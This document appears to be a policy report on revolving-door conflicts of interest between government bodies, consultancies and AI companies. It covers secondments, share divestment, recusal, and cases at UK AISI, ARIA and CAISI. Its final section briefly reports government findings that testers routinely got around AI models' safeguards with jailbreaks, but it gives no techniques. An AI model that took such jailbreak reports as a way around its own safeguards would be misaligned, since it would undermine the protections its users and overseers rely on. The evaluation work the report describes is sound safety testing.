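The best-known British case concerns how secondees use their knowledge after they return to their firms. In April 2013 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported on the role of the Big Four accounting firms in tax avoidance. The firms had been lending staff to the Treasury to advise on new tax law. The committee objected that these staff then returned with the inside knowledge to spot loopholes and show clients how to use them. Its main example was KPMG, whose staff had advised on the "patent box", a lower tax rate for profits from patents. KPMG afterwards produced a brochure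 on what the scheme could do for clients.

The firms answered that their staff gave technical advice and that the government decided policy. The committee was unconvinced and wanted a code of conduct to forbid the arrangement. It had good evidence that secondments were commercially valuable, which KPMG was openly advertising. Its evidence of leniency was weaker, because it did not identify a rule in which a secondee had deliberately left a loophole.

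The McCombs School of Business recounts a 2021 New York Times investigation into former Big Four tax lawyers at the US Treasury, who drafted regulations that benefited their clients and then returned to their old firms with promotions and higher pay. This sequence alone does not prove that the promotions and pay were given in exchange for the favourable rules.

The PwC Australia scandal was a clear breach of confidence. Peter Collins, a tax partner at the firm, signed confidentiality agreements when he advised the Australian government on planned laws against tax avoidance by multinationals. He passed details to colleagues, and PwC used them to approach multinationals about the coming rules. The Tax Practitioners Board, which registers Australian tax advisers, ended his registration and barred him from reapplying for two years.

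The affair became a national scandal in 2023, when a Senate committee published PwC Australia's internal emails. The firm's chief executive resigned, and the firm apologised for sharing confidential information and betraying the government's trust. It maintained that most people who received the emails were not knowingly involved in a breach. Later that year it sold its government consulting business for one Australian dollar.

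Collins was an outside adviser, not a secondee. He remained a PwC partner, with clients who stood to gain from what he heard, so he could use the information at once. A secondee normally puts client work aside during the posting, but the knowledge is still useful when they return. Permanent officials can also take such knowledge with them when they leave. George Mason University mentions another case, in which former staff of the American audit regulator who had joined KPMG tipped the firm off about the regulator's inspection plans.

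### Studies of capture in AI policy

Research on AI has so far examined how companies try to influence policy, not whether officials with industry ties decide differently. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with policy experts from government, academia and civil society, most of them in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI models. Each interviewee saw a list of ways industry can exert influence and said which mattered most at the time.

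The experts raised agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers discuss, in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, industry influence on academic research in 10, and companies' control of information in 9. The revolving door was not a leading concern, and the experts disagreed about it. Some thought it was not yet a major issue. Others expected it to grow once there were binding rules to interpret, because companies would then want to hire the people who had written them. One compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible experts were independent of the industry. Most interviewees did not think industry had captured American AI policy.

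These are informed opinions from a time when governments had barely begun to enforce rules on general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues had no set of official decisions to examine, so they could not have detected leniency even if it was common.

For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, searched 100 news articles for them and counted 249 instances. Only ten were revolving-door cases: six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. In four of the ten, the official also held a stake in a company while in office. The most common categories were attempts to shape public debate and evasion of existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright.

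The revolving door appeared in 24% of 25 articles drawn from a collection that researchers had shared among themselves, but in only 5% of the 75 Reuters articles that the team found through a systematic search around three international AI summits. The shared collection deliberately concentrated on regulation and capture, so the lower figure is the better guide to ordinary coverage. That figure still reflects only what Reuters reported, and routine secondments rarely make the news.

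The coding also required considerable judgement. Two people read each article independently, then settled the final labels together. Before that discussion, they did not agree on a single mechanism in 35 of the 100 articles. More importantly for the question of leniency, an article counted as an instance if an official had moved between government and industry, regardless of what that official went on to decide. Birhane and colleagues therefore say their results do not establish any effect on regulatory outcomes.

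## Conflict-of-interest rules and how they have worked in AI bodies

Conflict-of-interest rules work best on interests that someone can name in advance, such as an official's shares or past employers. Officials cannot list the assumptions they picked up at a lab, so the usual safeguards restrain financial interests better than loyalty or habit.

### What each safeguard can and cannot stop

| Safeguard | What it can stop | What it leaves |
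|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Secret interests, since colleagues and outsiders know where to look for favours | The interest itself |
| Divestment | Profit from decisions about the company | Friendships, shared outlook and hopes of a future job |
| Recusal | A direct part in decisions about a named company | Informal influence, and general decisions that happen to help the company |
| Confidentiality duty | Open use of secrets | Quiet use that nobody can trace |
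| Cooling-off period | An immediate move to a company, or immediate lobbying for it | Anything after the period ends |
| Rotation | Loyalty that grows through long contact with one company | Loyalty that people bring with them |
| Outside challenge | Weak reasoning or soft wording that reviewers can see | Tests that nobody ran |

Some of these tools barely apply to secondees. They can sell their shares, but they still have a job to return to at the firm, and if they were banned from rejoining it, the arrangement would no longer be a secondment. Their managers therefore have to rely mainly on recusal and confidentiality. Recusal should be fairly easy at the Takeover Panel, where a banker can stand aside from the home bank's bids and still have others to work on. But an AI testing institute deals with only a handful of competing labs, so a lab's secondee who stood aside from tests of both the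 home lab's models and its rivals' would have little left to test.

US bank supervisors rotate examiners between banks every few years so that none gets too close to a single bank. An AI institute could do the same, but the small number of labs would limit rotation. It could also run the same test on every lab's models, so that an unusually lenient result would stand out.

In 2016 the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the British government on ethics, found that fewer than a third of regulatory bodies had rules on the revolving door between regulators and industry, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Standards watchdog urges regulators to manage 'revolving door' properly*. The committee wanted such rules to cover staff at every level, and codes of conduct to cover secondees. It suggested that regulators keep recruits from regulating their recent employers and consider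 gardening leave, a paid break before the next job, for departing staff.

Criticism from outsiders is the main defence against shared assumptions. In its 2024 report on large language models, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee recommended that the government build external critique and red teaming (deliberate attempts to find fault) into its AI policy work, to guard against groupthink and unintended capture. It also asked the government to be more open about the safeguards that apply to people in prominent AI posts.

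### Ian Hogarth's shares

In June 2023, Ian Hogarth became chair of the taskforce that later became UK AISI. He owned shares in four companies whose business fell directly within its work: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), sets out the terms the department agreed with him. He sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and also in Faculty, a British AI company that the department considered outside the taskforce's scope.

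Hogarth received the June 2023 value of the shares, whatever they were worth when he sold them. If a stake rose from £100,000 on the day he took office to £300,000 when a buyer came forward, selling at the later price would gain him £200,000, some of which might reflect government decisions that he had influenced or known about early. He would also have a reason to delay the sale. At the June 2023 price, he would get £100,000 whenever he sold. The buyer would get the other £200,000 of value, so the buyer's identity matters, but the register does not name a buyer.

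Matt Clifford became the Prime Minister's AI Opportunities Adviser in January 2025. According to DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025), he signed an agreement under which he had to sell his Faculty shares for no more than they were worth at the time of signing. An adviser under such a price cap can't profit from a rise in the shares' value but can still lose money if it falls, and so has a reason to protect the company until the sale goes through.

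The register lists no sale of Hogarth's Stability AI shares, but records that he made arrangements to receive no personal financial gain from them. It does not describe those arrangements. Shares in private companies can be hard to sell, and Clifford's terms allowed for this by giving him six months before he and the department would have to reconsider.

Hogarth also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to pass on confidential information. He kept his job at Plural, a venture capital firm, but agreed to take no part in its decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope. The terms exempted small passive holdings through investment funds. They covered his known investments thoroughly but could not change his professional ties to the technology industry.

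Disclosure is less useful when someone has many interests. Clifford's register lists about 40 direct investments, whereas Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* counted interests in almost 500 technology firms. Much of the difference probably comes from Entrepreneur First, the venture capital firm he co-founded, which is a single entry among his shareholdings but invests in many start-ups. To find out whether a particular policy would benefit Clifford, a reader would have to trace those stakes separately.

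### Matt Clifford, ARIA and Anthropic

Clifford later faced a more public conflict as chair of ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency. ARIA's chair can learn about research plans that would interest AI companies, although the agency does not oversee them. He had also advised UK AISI, and DSIT's register listed him as a member of its advisory board in February 2025.

Officials learned on 31 July 2026 that Clifford intended to join Anthropic, according to a letter to MPs from the science minister, Chris McDonald (2026). In August they agreed terms that would let him hold both roles. He would stand aside from decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and safeguards would prevent the company from gaining an advantage from information he had obtained at ARIA.

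The appointment became public on 2 September, and *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the company defended it the same day. Anthropic said that Clifford would recuse himself from matters involving Anthropic, that ARIA and the business ministry had agreed to the arrangement, and that ARIA's executives made the decisions on procurement and programme spending. A chair who does not choose individual projects has fewer chances to favour a company, but can still influence the agency's strategy and the executives who do choose.

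In a letter of 4 September, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, still called the dual role a "clear conflict of interest", because ARIA invests taxpayers' money in research, much of it related to AI. She asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to the arrangement.

Clifford decided to resign on 6 September, and wrote that he did not want the Anthropic job to "distract from the vital work that ARIA does". McDonald let him stay until 6 November while the department began looking for a successor, but on stricter terms. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic during those two months. Clifford had to stand aside from decisions about the wider AI sector that might give Anthropic a disproportionate benefit, even indirectly. He also could not use his position to support Anthropic's fundraising or public profile, and ARIA had to report to the department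 every fortnight on its use of the safeguards.

Officials had judged the conflict manageable, so the rules did not force Clifford out. He resigned only after the appointment became public and drew criticism. McDonald said he was confident in the revised terms but asked officials to look at ways to strengthen the department's process. The ban on partnerships protected ARIA's impartiality, but it also stopped the agency from starting work with a leading AI company while ARIA's chair had a job there.

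None of these terms dealt with Clifford's contacts. An opinion article on openDemocracy, a political news site, argued that British start-ups would now have to compete for public contracts against someone who knew every senior politician and official who mattered. A cooling-off period would address this advantage more directly than recusal. The published conditions of his earlier post as the Prime Minister's adviser restricted investments and investment advice for ten weeks after it ended, but not lobbying.

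### Post-employment rules and the Tony Blair Institute

Britain's Business Appointment Rules govern the jobs that ministers and officials take after leaving government. The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised former ministers and the most senior officials until the government closed it in October 2025. The Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards took over its work on former ministers, and the Civil Service Commission its work on senior officials.

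The Civil Service Commission's *Application to establish an independent consultancy under the Business Appointment Rules* (2026) concerns a former permanent secretary, the top grade in a department. The Commission also advised on a former government digital chief, one grade lower, who wanted to join the advisory board of an AI trade body. Departments publish their own advice on the two senior grades below that, as DSIT did for 2025. A deputy director who leaves UK AISI for a lab would therefore normally get a decision from the department, not from the independent Commission.

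Rishi Sunak, who launched the institute as Prime Minister, became a paid senior adviser to Anthropic in 2025. ACOBA's *Business Appointment Application* (2025) found no evidence that the job was a reward for anything he had done in office. ACOBA told him not to lobby the UK government for Anthropic, advise the company on government contracts or initiate contact with the government on its behalf. It also limited his role to strategy, economics and geopolitics.

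These restrictions ran for two years from Sunak's last day in office. Fourteen months had already passed, so they lasted only about ten more, until July 2026. The duty not to use privileged information has no end date. The arrangement relied heavily on Sunak and Anthropic keeping their word. Sunak said the job was internal and involved no lobbying, and Anthropic confirmed in writing that it would follow the conditions.

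A secondment can undermine a lobbying ban. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* reported that the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank and consultancy, had hired Laura Gilbert, a senior official who led the government's AI programme, and then seconded her straight back to her old job at DSIT. Gilbert had set up the government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence.

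The way the rules define lobbying may leave a gap. ACOBA described lobbying as communication with the government that aims to influence a decision in the interests of the person or their employer. A secondee discusses policy with officials every day as a colleague, and few people would call that lobbying. A former official who is barred from lobbying their old department for an employer might therefore be seconded there and attend its meetings while still working for that employer.

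Gilbert told openDemocracy (2026) that she had returned briefly, on secondment from the Ellison Institute of Technology, a research organisation in Oxford, to hand over her technical team to an interim replacement. The Tony Blair Institute said that she had "agreed to help oversee the transfer of her team into DSIT". After four months she left the department again and became the institute's head of AI. OpenUK's *Dr Laura Gilbert* describes a different arrangement, in which the Ellison Institute employed her and lent her to the Tony Blair Institute and DSIT for one day a week each.

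A team that moves between departments needs a handover, and nobody has produced evidence that Gilbert used the posting to lobby. The gap would exist even if her reasons were good. The government could close it by deciding, before an official returns as a secondee, which subjects they must avoid because of their new employer.

The department had other secondees from organisations with an interest in AI policy. The Tony Blair Institute paid for Tom Westgarth, a policy adviser, to work there for 11 months from November 2024, partly on the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. The institute pointed out that he had announced the posting at the time. Faculty sent an employee for four months from October 2024, and the government declined to tell openDemocracy what that person worked on. Faculty has since won its two largest public contracts, from other departments. No evidence connects the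 secondment to the contracts, but outsiders cannot check for a conflict of interest without knowing what the secondee did. A government spokesperson said the usual propriety and ethics rules applied to all secondees.

### Paul Christiano's roles at OpenAI and CAISI

In the United States, Paul Christiano holds roles at both OpenAI and the government body that tests its models. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and later worked on model evaluations at the US AI Safety Institute. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) replaced that institute in June 2025, and Christiano became a senior technical adviser there. In September 2026 he returned to OpenAI as a board member.

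Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano was joining the boards of OpenAI and its nonprofit. According to the more precise announcement by the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, he has a seat on the Foundation's board and is a non-voting observer on the company's. He also joined the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI.

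Christiano kept his government role. The Foundation said in a footnote that, as a CAISI adviser, he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. Recusing him from evaluations of other companies' models makes sense because a bad result for a competitor could help OpenAI. But CAISI exists largely to evaluate models, and Christiano has unusual experience in that work, so CAISI loses much of what he could contribute.

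Recusal also cannot remove what Christiano already knows about CAISI's methods. He now helps oversee safety at a company that might want to know how the government will test its next model. The Foundation's announcement mentions no separate confidentiality terms, although federal ethics rules forbid officials from misusing non-public information. Christiano's position resembles that of the German accounting regulators who sat on company boards while in office. His recusal should at least prevent him from personally treating OpenAI's models leniently at CAISI.

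### Who has led CAISI in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI. He lost the post within days, and accounts of the reason differ. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* cites a similar report in The Hill, which put his departure four days after he started. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that Burns was still completing the formalities of joining, and that the Commerce Department said only that it had decided to go in a different direction.

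Burns's industry ties therefore probably affected the appointment. The likely reason was Anthropic's dispute with the administration, which arose after the company refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, rather than officials' fear of leniency towards AI companies in general. An ordinary conflict-of-interest review would have checked whether Burns still owned shares in his former employers and identified which decisions he should avoid.

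His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during the first Trump administration. Fall resigned in July after three months, although a Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman then became acting director while continuing to run CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Raman was dean of engineering at Purdue University before he joined NIST, according to NIST (2026).

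By November the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and it still had no permanent director. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that the government might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closer ties to the President could bring the centre more prominence and money. If the critics are right, a ban on hiring from the labs would not have helped, since the pressure would come from the government.

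### Whether UK AISI publishes unwelcome findings

UK AISI has published results that were probably unwelcome to the labs. In May 2024 it reported that all the models it had tested, which it did not name, were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. In November 2024 UK AISI and its American counterpart published tests of a named model, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reported that testers could routinely get around its safeguards. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, UK AISI said it had found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it had tested, though some had become much harder to break.

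These publications are good evidence against the suspicion that the institute hides everything awkward to keep its access to models, but weaker evidence that it is as strict as it should be. Researchers already knew that jailbreaks worked on every major lab's models, so the findings did not put any one company at much of a disadvantage. Outsiders also see only what the institute chooses to publish, so its public record could look the same if it had softened or withheld a more damaging result.
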